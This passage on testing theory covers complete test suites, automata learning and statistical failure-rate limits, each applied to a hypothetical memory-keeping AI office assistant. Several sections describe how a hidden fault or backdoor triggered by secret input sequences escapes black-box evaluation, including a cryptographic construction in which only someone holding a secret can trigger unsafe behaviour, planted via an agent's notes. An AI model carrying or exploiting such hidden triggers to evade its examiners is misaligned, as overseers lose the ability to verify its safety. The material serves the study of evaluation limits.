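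The same fault can be hidden in the controller. Suppose a faulty controller behaves correctly until it is in one particular state and then receives one particular sequence of 11 inputs. It needs 10 extra states to record how much of the sequence has arrived. There are 10 × 5^11, or about 488 million, combinations of state and sequence, and each test input completes at most one of them. So every complete suite for a limit of 20 states contains at least 488 million inputs. For a limit of 40 states, the minimum is 4.7 × 10^22 inputs, which would take about 1.5 billion years at a million inputs a second.

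Researchers have made complete suites smaller since 1978. Larrauri and Bloem explain in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) that most improvements concern the separating sequences at the end of each test. These methods produce smaller suites than the W-method in experiments but not in the worst case, and Larrauri and Bloem call the arbitrary inputs in the middle of each test unavoidable. Kruger and colleagues shorten the middle part, but only with an added assumption. They reduce one suite for a toy coffee machine from 112 tests to 12 by assuming that two of the four inputs never lead to new states.

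The lock is a worst case, and many ordinary faults are much easier to trigger. Testers who cannot run a complete suite often run a random sample of it instead. Smetsers and colleagues did this to look for reachable error states in a set of programs. They also ran a fuzzer, a tool that repeatedly alters its test inputs and keeps the changes that make new parts of the program run. The fuzzer found more error states overall but missed some that the sampled tests found. Both methods found real faults without a complete suite, but neither could show that no faults remained.

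The worst case matters more if somebody may have hidden a fault on purpose, because an obvious way to hide one is to have a secret input sequence trigger it. Language models are particularly exposed because they have many possible inputs. If each token counts as one input and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10^25 possible five-token phrases.

### What the theorem assumes

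The limit on the number of states is only one of the conditions. The table lists the main ones, from Chow and from Lee and Yannakakis, and compares the two hypothetical systems.

| Condition | Small controller | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The specification gives the correct output and next state for every state and input | An engineer can write a table with 50 rows | Violated: nobody can write such a specification |
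| The examiner knows the full set of inputs and can try each one | There are 5 inputs | Violated: an input can be any email |
| The same history always produces the same outputs | True of ordinary digital logic | Violated when the software samples replies at random |
| The system does not change into a different system during the tests | True if nobody updates it | Violated if the provider replaces the model |
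| The reset always works | Usually true if switching off the power clears the memory | Violated if notes, files or emails survive the reset |
| The real system has at most m states, for a known m | The memory size gives a usable limit | The only provable limits are too large to use |

The assistant's notes can change without violating the fourth condition, since they are part of its state. Switching to a new version of the underlying model violates it, because the tests before and after the change would be run on different machines.

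Engineers can repair several of these violations by fixing the random seed, keeping the same model version throughout the tests, and restoring a complete snapshot before each test. The snapshot is worth the effort even for small machines. Lee and Yannakakis report that without a reliable reset, the only known methods that are efficient for every machine use randomness and succeed with high probability rather than certainty.

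The lack of a specification is harder to fix. The W-method uses the specification to find the access and separating sequences and to decide whether each output is correct. An examiner who has only a list of forbidden actions can still recognise some failures, but has no transition table from which to build the suite.

There is also no workable state limit for the assistant as a whole. Peleska (2008) considers the limits set by hardware far too large for practical equivalence testing. If the examiner based m on the notes file, which has 2^8,000,000 possible contents, the number of tests would be the number of inputs raised to a power with about 2.4 million digits.

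A large memory does not always rule out the method. Chow's comment printer stores text in a buffer of unlimited length, but he could test its design as a machine with four states because the buffer's contents never affect which operation the program performs next. His method explicitly excludes programs in which variables or counters affect the order of operations. The office assistant's notes can affect almost anything it does, so an examiner has no comparable reason to ignore them.

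The theorem can still apply to a part of the assistant that has little memory. Suppose an ordinary program stands between the language model and the mailbox. It blocks every deletion until the user presses a confirmation button, then allows one deletion and blocks the next. This program works the same way as the turnstile, with the confirmation as the coin and the deletion as the push. If its code shows that it stores only one bit, passing three tests establishes that it behaves as specified. The certificate then covers only deletions that pass through this program, so somebody still has to show that the assistant has no other way to delete an email.

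## Replacing the bound on states with other assumptions

In 1964, Hennie asked for tests that stay practical when a fault can add many states. The W-method did not meet this request, because few systems come with a small, trustworthy limit on the number of states. In 2025, Vaandrager and Melse proposed an answer that limits how far a faulty system's states can lie from familiar ones, instead of how many there are.

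### Depth instead of size

An examiner with a specification can choose a set A of access sequences, one for each specified state. The new assumption is that every state of the real system can be reached by some sequence from A followed by at most k more inputs, so k is a limit on depth.

Vaandrager and Melse call a test suite k-A-complete if every wrong system that satisfies this assumption fails at least one test. The suite must also detect every system in which two different sequences from A lead to equivalent states, however many other states it has. This requirement adds little work, because the specification's states at the ends of those sequences differ, and a separating sequence exposes the error. With this requirement, the new guarantee includes the old one, because a k-A-complete suite is also complete for systems with at most k extra states.

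The main example is a model of the server side of TCP, the protocol that delivers internet data in order, as implemented in the FreeBSD operating system. The model has 55 states and 13 inputs, and so 715 transitions. The access sequences use 54 of these to reach every state except the starting one. In a faulty server, each of the other 661 transitions could lead to a new state, and the 13 transitions from each of those states could lead to 8,593 more in total. With k = 2, the faulty server can therefore have up to 55 + 661 + 8,593 = 9,309 states.

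The W-method already produces k-A-complete suites if the middle part of each test has up to k + 1 inputs. For the TCP server and k = 2, this requires at most 55 × 2,380 × 54 tests (about 7.1 million), which would run in 12 minutes at 10,000 a second. By Chow's theorem, this suite catches every wrong server with up to 57 states. The new theorem extends the guarantee to servers with thousands of states, provided no state takes too many inputs to reach.

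The same calculation for the small controller, with its 10 specified states and 5 inputs, gives:

| Depth k | Tests, at most | States covered by the old theorem | States a covered system may have under the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 540 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2,790 | 11 | 51 |
| 2 | 14,040 | 12 | 256 |
| 3 | 70,290 | 13 | 1,281 |
| 5 | 1.8 million | 15 | 32,031 |

The last column means that 2,790 tests catch every wrong 51-state controller whose states all lie within one input of the known ones. A combination lock with 51 states is much deeper, though, and no suite of this size can rule it out.

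The new theorem also explains why the six W-method tests for one extra state catch the faulty five-state turnstile. Each of the turnstile's five states is at most one input away from a state that the access sequences reach.

### Which older methods qualify

Several methods that testers developed to shorten the W-method's suites also turn out to be k-A-complete, while others are not.

| Always k-A-complete | Not always k-A-complete |
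|---|---|
| W, Wp, HSI, UIOv, ADS, hybrid ADS | H, SPY, SPYH |

All nine are complete when the examiner limits the number of states. The SPYH method produced the suite of five turnstile tests that misses the five-state fault. That suite is complete for turnstiles with up to three states and has one test fewer than the W-method's.

Some of these savings depend on the limit on the number of states. If an examiner can show that two input sequences lead to the same state in both the specification and the real system, the examiner needs to run each follow-up test after only one of them. The SPY method uses this shortcut. But the proof that two sequences lead to the same state may rely on the system having few states, and it can fail when the examiner assumes only limited depth.

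Vaandrager and Melse give a sufficient condition for k-A-completeness that a program can check in time proportional to the square of the number of points in the test tree. Someone who receives a certificate with its test suite can therefore check the suite without knowing how the tester generated it. The condition is not necessary, so a suite that fails the check may still be k-A-complete. The check is practical for trees with a few thousand points but not for the trees with millions of points that larger examples produce.

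### Why depth is easier to judge

A single unspecified true-or-false variable in the controller raised the W-method's suite to 5.5 billion tests. Suppose this variable is a flag, and one of the five inputs switches it on in any state, although that input should do nothing. Each of the ten new states is then one input away from a known state, so k = 1 is enough, and the examiner needs at most 2,790 tests.

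Three independent flags of this kind would multiply the number of states by eight but increase the depth only to three. In general, adding a separate variable multiplies the number of states but usually only adds to the number of inputs needed to set all the variables. An engineer who cannot list all the states may still be able to tell from the design how many inputs that takes.

The number of tests needed depends on where a fault can be triggered as well as on how many states it adds. If the flag can be switched on in only one of the ten states, the farthest flagged state may be ten inputs from the nearest known state. The examiner then needs k = 10, which brings the number of tests back to 5.5 billion.

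Vaandrager and Melse leave open the question of how often real faults are shallow. They cite experiments by Hübner, Huang and Peleska, who inserted faults into software for a speed monitor and an airbag controller. Suites from the W and Wp methods detected more of these faults than random tests did, even among faults outside the range that the suites are guaranteed to cover. These results support using the suites, but they do not show that a particular product satisfies the depth assumption.

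Memory that fills slowly violates the assumption. A counter that goes up by one with each input reaches a new state at every step, so its depth grows as fast as its number of states. The examiner could add longer sequences to A, but the assumption covers every state, so A would need a sequence that ends within k inputs of each value of the counter. With k = 2, a 32-bit counter would require more than a billion sequences.

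For the office assistant, depth is a problem if the notes grow a line at a time. At 100 characters per request, the assistant takes 10,000 requests to fill its one-megabyte file. Users could fill the file much faster by pasting in long texts, which would make many of its states shallow. But each of those texts is a different input, and even with k = 0 a W-method suite has to test every input in every specified state.

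### Machines with many inputs, and machines with effects

Researchers have extended complete test suites to more complicated machines. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) deals with machines whose transitions depend on conditions on the input, such as whether a number exceeds a threshold. It reduces testing such a machine to ordinary tests on a finite set of concrete inputs. This can help when many inputs have the same effect, but the assistant's emails do not fall neatly into a few groups, since changing one word can reverse an instruction. The method also still requires a limit on the number of distinguishable reachable states and a reliable reset.

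*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* extends the W-method to machines whose transitions have what programmers call effects. It derives complete suites for non-deterministic automata and for weighted automata with integer weights. In a non-deterministic automaton, an input may lead to several possible next states, and the automaton accepts a sequence if at least one path ends in an accepting state. In a weighted automaton, each transition has a numerical weight, and the automaton computes a total over all paths.

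One of its examples does involve memory. The task is to accept a sequence of a's and b's if the letter n places before the last one is an a. A deterministic machine has to store the last n + 1 letters, which takes 2^(n+1) states. A non-deterministic automaton needs only n + 2 states, because one of its possible paths starts counting letters at the right a. For n = 20, the deterministic machine has about two million states and the non-deterministic one has 22. With k = 0, the new method needs at most 22 × 3 × 22 = 1,452 tests, while a suite for the deterministic machine would need at least millions of tests.

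However, the smaller suite has a weaker guarantee for deterministic machines. It covers non-deterministic automata whose states the examiner can build up from the states that 22 known sequences reach, and the deterministic ones among these have at most 22 states. If the real system stores the last 21 letters in ordinary memory, the suite may miss a fault that affects one particular combination of them.

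Neither worked example resembles an agent's notes, and the general theory excludes the most obvious way to model them, which is as a file that later instructions can overwrite. The theory requires effects to be commutative, meaning the order of two independent effects must not matter. Writes to such a file are not commutative. If the office assistant stores "ask before deleting" and then "delete without asking", it ends with a different rule than if the instructions arrive in the opposite order.

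The theory applies in principle to automata with random transitions, but each test would have to reveal the exact probability of every output. An examiner who runs a language model repeatedly can only estimate those probabilities. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* leaves this problem for future work.

### Learning the machine from its answers

All of these methods start from a specification. An examiner who has only a list of requirements, such as "never open the valve while the pump is off", can instead build a model of the system from tests and then check the model against the requirements.

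Dana Angluin published the best-known algorithm for this in 1987. The learner can make two kinds of query. In an output query, the learner asks what the system does on a given sequence of inputs, and the examiner runs the system to find out. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a proposed model is correct, and the answer is either yes or a sequence on which the model and the system differ.

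The learner records its results in a table. Each row represents a history, and each column represents a sequence of inputs that might follow. For now, the learner treats histories with the same outputs in every column as one state. If one more input leads from a known state to a row that matches no known state, the learner adds a state. Once every such row matches a known state, the learner has a complete model and asks whether it is correct. A counterexample leads to new rows or columns and at least one new state, so for a system with n states the learner proposes at most n models.

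For the turnstile, the learner finds two states by trying a push after a reset and a push after one coin. It then runs the same three tests as the complete suite for a limit of two states. In each test, the result of the last push matches one of the known states, and the learner proposes the correct two-state model.

The faulty turnstile that stores a second coin passes those tests too, so a learner would build the same model of it until an equivalence query produced a counterexample. A black-box examiner cannot answer that query with certainty, so learning still needs an assumption. In practice, examiners replace the query with tests, either a random sample or a suite that is complete under some assumption. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) already lists k-A-completeness among the guarantees such suites can provide.

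Kruger and colleagues also shorten their test suites by assuming that some inputs matter only during an opening phase, such as a login, or that certain inputs belong together in groups. Their program favours whichever assumption has produced counterexamples so far. On 23 models of industrial controllers, with a budget of 100 million inputs and resets per run, it learned 12 completely in at least 80% of runs, compared with 3 for the standard method. But they point out that a black-box tester cannot check whether the assumptions hold.

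### Black-box checking

In 1999, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed a method they called black-box checking, in which examiners check each model against the requirements as soon as the learner proposes it. A program called a model checker searches the model for a sequence that violates a requirement.

If the model violates a requirement on some input sequence, the examiner runs that sequence on the real system. Either the system also violates the requirement, or its output differs from the model's prediction and the learner uses the difference to improve the model. If the model satisfies all the requirements, the examiner tests whether the system matches it, and the learner uses any mismatch to improve the model. If no test finds a mismatch, the examiner stops and reports no evidence of a violation.

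In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tried this on 77 models that earlier researchers had learned from real systems. Eight came from Bluetooth chips, six from SSH servers for remote login, and 33 from implementations of DTLS, an encryption protocol. The other 30 modeled controllers and were based on software from the chip-equipment maker ASML. Each model came with a list of safety requirements. The largest had thousands of states, and some had more than 100 inputs.

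When the learner could recover the full model, black-box checking found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed when checking only the final model. Most of the saving was in queries that test whether a model is correct. Black-box checking needed 1.9% as many of those, and 27.2% as many of the queries that build the model.

A model can be far from complete and still reveal a fault. One ASML controller had 3,966 states and violated 5 of its 17 requirements. Black-box checking found all five violations with models averaging 29 states. Across all the ASML controllers, it found 94% of the violations.

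Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with a tester that chose inputs at random from those it had not yet tried in each state of the specification. On 27 violated requirements from some of the simpler systems, black-box checking found every violation in all 50 repetitions. The random tester found 19 of them at least once and only 7 in every repetition, even though it could run ten times as many tests as the number of queries black-box checking had needed. The experiment did not include complete test suites, so it does not show how much better black-box checking is than the W-method.

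Pellen and colleagues suggest that depth explains the limits of existing test methods. With up to 200 inputs, complete suites are practical only for k up to 2, and a requirement may have a specification with just two states. Many states of the real system probably lie more than two inputs from any that such a small specification describes. A learner keeps adding access sequences as it discovers states, so testing with the same k reaches further into the system. A combination lock remains just as hard, because its outputs don't show when part of the code is correct.

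### Finding a fault and ruling faults out

If black-box checking reports a violation and the requirement is correct, the violation is certain, however poor the model was, because the examiner has seen it happen on the real system. A report of no violation depends entirely on the model and on the tests that compared it with the system.

The evaluation measured only how quickly the method finds faults. The researchers simulated each system from a known model, so they could tell when the learner had the correct answer. For most systems they skipped the final correctness check at that point, because their test generator would otherwise have continued forever. An examiner of a real product has no such model to compare against and must decide when to stop testing.

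One DTLS server in the study, an older version of Scandium, had 1,007 states and violated 10 of its 18 requirements. Within its budget, black-box checking learned models with an average of 46 states and found 9 of the 10 violations. If the missed violation had been the server's only fault, the examiner would have found no violations.

The examiner can turn a clean result into a certificate by finishing with a k-A-complete test suite built from the final model. If the system passes, it satisfies the requirements that the model satisfies, unless it has a state that is more than k inputs away from the end of every one of the model's access sequences. An engineer with access to the design can then try to show that no such state exists.

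Learning from examples is also possible for AI agents, but with weaker guarantees. Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, built a model from three successful runs of an agent that operated a code editor. Their program compared screenshots and kept the steps that every successful path had to pass through. It then correctly classified all 25 other runs, 14 of which had failed. The agent's own reports of success or failure were right 82.2% of the time. The researchers had caused 11 of the failures by leaving out an editor extension, so the fault in those runs was in the product rather than the agent.

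This method checks whether the agent completed its task, but a safety certificate needs more than that. A new run passes if it contains the essential steps in the right order and ends correctly, whatever else happens. An office assistant that sends the requested email and also deletes the invoices could pass. The model describes screens but not the agent's memory, so it cannot predict what the agent will do once its notes have changed.

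### Automata extracted from recurrent networks

Researchers also use automata learning to replace a recurrent network with a small model that people can inspect. If the examiner answers equivalence queries by random sampling, the result has a probably approximately correct guarantee. Kruger and colleagues note that Angluin introduced this approach to learning too.

The examiner first chooses a probability distribution over input sequences. If the automaton and the network disagree on more than a share ε of the sequences from this distribution, the probability that N independent samples show no disagreement is less than (1 − ε)^N. To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to have:

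**N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε**

For example, with ε = 0.1% and δ = 1%, the examiner needs 4,606 sequences without a disagreement. If a sample contains a disagreement, the learner proposes a new automaton and the examiner draws a new sample. To keep the overall risk below 1%, the examiner can allow a risk of 0.5% for the first automaton, 0.25% for the second and so on. Each halving adds about 693 sequences to the required sample.

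The formula does not include the network's size, so the examiner does not need to assume a limit on the number of states or their depth. The examiner must instead assume that the sequences in use will come from the same distribution as the samples. If the sampled sequences had at most 100 inputs, the guarantee would not cover longer ones.

Even for sequences like the samples, the guarantee allows some disagreement. A controller that processes a million sequences a year could differ from its automaton on 1,000 of them, and the formula gives no reason to expect those differences to be harmless. A model checker may prove that the automaton never opens the valve at the wrong time, on sequences of any length, but the proof does not cover the network, which may open the valve at the wrong time when the two disagree. The examiner can therefore support, at best, a claim about how often the network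 fails.

Recent work extends extraction to more kinds of network and input. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, address very large or infinite sets of possible inputs, such as lists of decimal numbers. Their learner uses a fixed set of examples instead of choosing new queries. They compare it with earlier methods on networks trained to recognise the Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple patterns. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses tree automata, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets. An ordinary finite automaton cannot track brackets nested to unlimited depth, so it can only approximate a network that does.

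An examiner who can read a network's internal values can sometimes do better than sampling. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies recurrent networks that read a stream of bits and report whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. It treats the hidden vector after each sequence as a state and traces which vector each possible next bit leads to. Two sequences that lead to exactly the same vector can share a state, because every later input will affect them in the same way. Once no input leads to a new vector, the states and transitions form a finite automaton that describes the network on sequences of every length, with no need for a probability distribution.

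That argument requires the vectors to be identical. If an examiner merges vectors that are only nearly equal, later inputs may magnify the difference until the network gives different outputs. The automaton would then be an approximation again, and the examiner would need a separate limit on how far the difference can grow.

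## Estimating failure rates from sampled histories

An examiner can estimate how often a system fails without building a model of it. The examiner draws histories at random from the stated pattern of use, runs each one from a reset, and counts how many contain a failure. As with the random samples used to compare a recurrent network with its extracted automaton, the calculation does not depend on the size of the memory, so the method also works for the office assistant.

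### The zero-failure limit

The formula for extracted automata applies here too, with failures in place of disagreements. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn history contains at least one failure, and m the number of independent histories. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of m clean histories falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ ln 20 / m ≈ 3/m**

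If a system is tested on n independently sampled histories and never fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. This limit is 3% after 100 histories and 0.1% after 3,000. If the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of test campaigns of the same size would have no failures. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

One failure among the m histories raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/m, and two failures raise it to 6.3/m. The examiner has to fix the number of histories in advance. An examiner who adds more histories after each failure, until the limit is low enough, will pass a bad system more than 5% of the time. If the developer repairs the fault, the examiner has to restart the count, because the earlier clean histories came from a different system.

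*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) gives a valid way to decide during testing whether to continue, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the model lacks the capability. It also corrects for certificates that make several claims at once. With ten claims, a simple correction is to test each at 99.5% confidence, which takes about 5,300 clean histories for a limit of 0.1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also checked published evaluations and found that several widely cited findings that a model lacked a dangerous capability rested on too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

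### Why a whole history counts once

The office assistant's 3,000 test histories might have 200 interactions each, or 600,000 in total. The interactions in a history share the same notes, so they are not independent, and the examiner cannot divide 3 by 600,000 to claim fewer than five failures per million interactions. Suppose that in one history out of 5,000 the assistant records the rule about deletions wrongly on the first day, and then breaks it at every deletion request. That history contains dozens of failures, and the others contain none. Making the histories longer would add failures to the bad history without making the examiner more likely to draw it.

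From the clean histories, the examiner can conclude only that at most 0.1% of interactions fail on average, because a history that goes wrong may go wrong at every step. This limit is 200 times as high as it would be if interactions failed independently. If the examiner instead runs a single history of 600,000 interactions, m is 1 and the formula gives a limit of 95%.

The histories must also be independent. If the assistant's notes survive the reset, the 3,000 histories are one long history. If the examiner writes 30 scripts and runs each 100 times, there may be only 30 independent histories, because repeating a script that cannot trigger a fault will not reveal it. The limit is then 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

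### From 200 interactions to 2,000

If 3,000 sampled histories of 200 interactions each contain no failures, the examiner can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of such histories contain one. If 10,000 people each use the assistant for 200 interactions, about ten could still encounter a failure.

The result does not cover histories of 2,000 interactions. If every interaction had the same small chance of failure, whatever came before it, a history of 2,000 would be equivalent to ten histories of 200, and the limit would be 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. But a system with memory can behave differently, and experiments with agents have found failures that become more frequent as memory accumulates. If the assistant summarises its notes at interaction 1,500 and drops the rule about deletions, every history of 2,000 may contain a failure even though every test passed.

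Butler and Finelli (1993) raise this problem in a footnote in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which studies programs that receive a steady stream of inputs, as flight controls do. If a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, the probability of a failure within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). This formula assumes that p stays constant, but Butler and Finelli point out that a design flaw can corrupt the program's internal state, which may affect later outputs. If p changes over time, the examiner has to put the system in a random state from a particular moment of the mission, supply random inputs, and repeat this for every moment of interest.

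For the assistant, this would mean starting tests from notes files that many different users had built up over 500, 1,000 or 1,500 interactions. The alternative is to run 3,000 complete histories of 2,000 interactions each, a total of six million interactions. At ten seconds per interaction, that would take one copy of the assistant almost two years, or 100 copies about a week. If notes count for less as calendar time passes, as in the design by Lam and colleagues, the examiner also has to simulate the passage of time.

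### Failures too rare to observe

If failures occur at a constant rate, the same calculation works in hours. After T hours without a failure, the 95% limit is 3/T per hour. To show that a system fails less than once in 10^9 hours, the examiner needs three billion failure-free hours, which would take about 342,000 years when testing one copy.

Butler and Finelli use an example ten times stricter, a 10^−9 probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. They calculate how long an examiner would wait, on average, to see one failure.

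| Copies on test | Failure-free years needed for one failure in 10^9 hours | Average years until one failure in Butler and Finelli's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 | 1,140,000 |
| 10 | 34,200 | 114,000 |
| 100 | 3,420 | 11,400 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 114 |

They considered testing more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system too expensive in most cases. Copies of an assistant are cheaper, and a million of them would accumulate three billion hours of operation in about four months. Somebody would still have to judge whether each output was correct. No history in that test would be longer than about four months, so the test would miss a fault that occurs only after five months of notes.

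Systems that receive few inputs are easier to test if each input can be treated as an independent trial. In Butler and Finelli's example, if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for one with a single input a day. If the response depends on memory, the examiner has to supply the whole history and loses much of the advantage.

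Engineers have tried to avoid such long tests by extrapolating from the repairs they make. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive bugs. The target, at ten inputs a second, was a probability of 2.8 × 10^−15 per input. If the trend continued, programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing.

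Another approach is to combine several less reliable programs. Suppose three teams separately write versions of the same program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails in one hour out of 10,000, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail in the same hour about three times in 100 million hours. An examiner could check each version in 30,000 hours. But the examiner would also have to show that the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish this for such rare failures.

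Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise find, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. They add that usually no one rigorously demonstrates that software in the most critical roles meets these requirements.

A clean record predicts little without other evidence. If a Bayesian calculation starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). Under this assumption, a system that has run for one year without a failure has an even chance of getting through the next year. To confidently predict a much longer run without a failure, the examiner needs good reasons from outside the tests to expect a low failure rate.

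### A condition that tests rarely meet

All these limits assume that the examiner draws test histories from the same distribution as real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint by Vishal Srivastava of Johns Hopkins University, calculates how large the error can be when this assumption fails.

Suppose two versions of the assistant behave identically unless the notes have lost the rule about deletions, in which case the safe version still asks before deleting and the unsafe version deletes without asking. Let ε be the probability of this condition in a test history and δ its probability in use. Let L be the extra harm the unsafe version does when the condition holds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The unsafe version's average harm in use is then higher by δL.

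With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of m sampled histories meets the condition. The test records are then the same for both versions, and the examiner has to give both the same estimate. Since the true risks are δL apart, the two errors add up to at least δL, or δL/2 on average. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* uses a looser argument and obtains half of this. For at least one of the two versions, the expected error in the estimated risk is at least:

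**(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m**

Suppose the notes lose the rule in 20% of histories in use but in only one out of 10,000 test histories, because most test histories are short. The unsafe version then always does full harm, so L is 1.

| Test histories | 95% limit if all are clean | Chance that none meets the condition | Expected error in the risk, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% | 4.5 percentage points |
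| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% | 3.7 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% | 1.8 percentage points |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% | 0.2 percentage points |

After 3,000 test histories without a failure, the examiner could correctly state that fewer than 0.1% of histories like the tests contain one, but the unsafe version would fail in 20% of histories in actual use.

If the assistant loses the rule only after 1,500 interactions and every test stops after 200, ε is zero. The factor (1 − ε)^m therefore stays at 1 however many histories the examiner runs, and the error never falls below δL/4, or 5 percentage points in this example. The examiner can raise ε by starting some tests from notes that no longer contain the rule, but only if they think of that condition first.

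An examiner who chooses each test based on earlier answers faces a much smaller guaranteed error, (εL/4)(1 − mε). This bound has ε in place of δ because the proof places the dangerous inputs at random, which makes them as rare in use as in the tests. The paper uses cryptography to make them common in use while keeping them rare for such an examiner. The model reacts only to a pair of numbers that match under a secret function, and someone in the deployment environment knows how to produce such pairs. An examiner without the secret could not find one in any practical amount of time, assuming that the functions are as hard to invert as cryptographers believe. Someone could plant such a pair in an agent's notes, but ordinary use would not produce one by accident.

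This is a preprint by a single author, and one of its later proofs still contains a bound that is then described as insufficient. The bound in the table does not depend on that proof, and the argument for it is short enough to check by hand. It requires independent samples, an examiner with no data from real use, and two versions that behave identically whenever the condition is absent. An unsafe assistant may show signs of the problem earlier, for example by forgetting less important rules first. The paper's results are explicitly limited to constructed worst cases and do not show that ordinary trained models behave this way.

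### Several kinds of use at once

The pattern of use may also differ between groups of users. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask how many tests an examiner needs to estimate a model's failure rate in several environments at once. An environment is a probability distribution over tasks, such as the requests one company department sends to the assistant.

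If the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow in proportion to the number of environments. Looking only for the worst environment does not reduce the number of tests, because any environment might be the worst.

If the environments overlap, one set of tests can serve them all. The examiner draws tasks from a single mixed distribution q. To estimate the failure rate in environment p, the examiner multiplies each result by p/q, the ratio of the task's probability in that environment to its probability in the tests. A task that is five times as common in the legal department as in the tests counts five times in the legal department's estimate. Large ratios make the estimates unstable, so the cost depends on how large they get:

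**tests ≈ (1 + V) × log(number of environments / allowed risk of error) / (margin of error)²**

This holds up to a constant factor. For each environment, take the average of (p/q − 1)² over tasks drawn from q; V is the smallest value that the largest of these averages can take over all choices of q. The quantity 1 + V is 1 if all environments are identical and 50 if there are 50 environments that do not overlap.

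Suppose instead that 90% of each department's requests come from a common pool and 10% are of a kind only that department sends. The best q draws 56% of the tests from the common pool and divides the other 44% equally among the 50 departments. Then 1 + V is about 2.6, so the examiner needs roughly a twentieth as many tests as for 50 separate departments.

One of the results concerns whole sequences, so it also covers systems with memory. Suppose each history consists of k inputs of two kinds, such as deletion requests and other requests, and each user sends deletion requests with a fixed probability that differs from user to user. An examiner can estimate the failure rate for every possible probability at once, and the number of histories needed grows roughly as the square root of k, so going from 200 inputs per history to 2,000 requires a little over three times as many histories. The system's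 behavior may depend on its history in any way, but the inputs must be independent of each other, and emails about the same project are not independent.

The method still cannot extend results from short histories to long ones. The ratio p/q is defined only if the tests can produce every task that the environment can. Tests that stop at 200 interactions have zero probability of producing a history of 2,000, so no weighting of their results can estimate the failure rate on histories that long.

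### Rules without exceptions

A single failure disproves a safety claim such as "the assistant never deletes without asking." Wu and colleagues prove that black-box tests cannot in general support such a claim, even when the examiner knows the program is small.

The proof concerns programs that read n bits and output 0 for correct behaviour or 1 for a failure. The examiner has to estimate how many of the 2^n possible inputs cause a failure. The proof compares a program that never fails with one that fails on a block of W consecutive inputs at a random position. The faulty program can be very small, because it needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies in the block. If the examiner makes T queries and T × W ≤ 2^(n−2), all of them miss the block with probability at least 3/4, and both programs then give the same answers.

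With 64-bit inputs, an examiner could get correct answers to two billion queries and still be unable to tell a perfect program from one that fails on two billion inputs. That is far more queries than the number of bits needed to write the program down. Unlike the argument from the longest test, this result doesn't depend on memory or a delayed failure, because the failing inputs are available from the start and the examiner never tries one. For a system with memory, each input would be a whole history, so there would be many more possible inputs.

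Despite this argument, random tests can support a claim about the failure rate. If two billion of 2^64 inputs fail, the failure rate is about one in nine billion, well below the upper limit that two billion random tests without a failure would give. The examiner can correctly certify that failures are rare, but not that there are none.

Some kinds of program are exceptions. A parity function picks some of the input bits and reports whether an odd number of them are ones. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a fault cannot be confined to a few inputs. If an examiner knows that the program computes some parity function, 20 random tests will miss a wrong one less than once in a million times. Nobody has shown anything similar for language models. Wu and colleagues expect their negative result to extend to neural networks, but they have not proved it.

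### The dispute over statistical certificates

Researchers disagree about whether a statistical result counts as a certificate. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue that such a result should be the core of every certificate for a system that learns from data. They also criticise a draft of the EU's AI Act for demanding documentation without testable quality requirements. Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, which inspects and certifies products.

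Their main argument is that nobody can predict a large trained network's behaviour analytically, so people have to measure it, as they measure a drug's effect in a randomised trial. For a valid measurement, they require a description of the intended use precise enough to draw random samples from, minimum performance requirements based on a risk analysis, and a test on fresh random samples. They reject fixed test sets for certification because information about a fixed set will eventually leak into training.

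Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, adds that a single failure proves little about a system expected to make occasional mistakes. He also shows that measured accuracy can mislead when the test sample has a different mix of inputs from actual use. In his example, an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy, while another uses the opposite mixture and reports 86%. Both figures are correct for their samples, but a German customer would experience 90.7% accuracy, given the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany.

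Some researchers already use "certifiable" in a statistical sense. *Cer-Eval* (2025) calls an evaluation of a language model certifiable if it gives a confidence interval that contains the true score with high probability. Its method chooses test questions adaptively, which reduces the number needed by 20% to 40% at 95% confidence.

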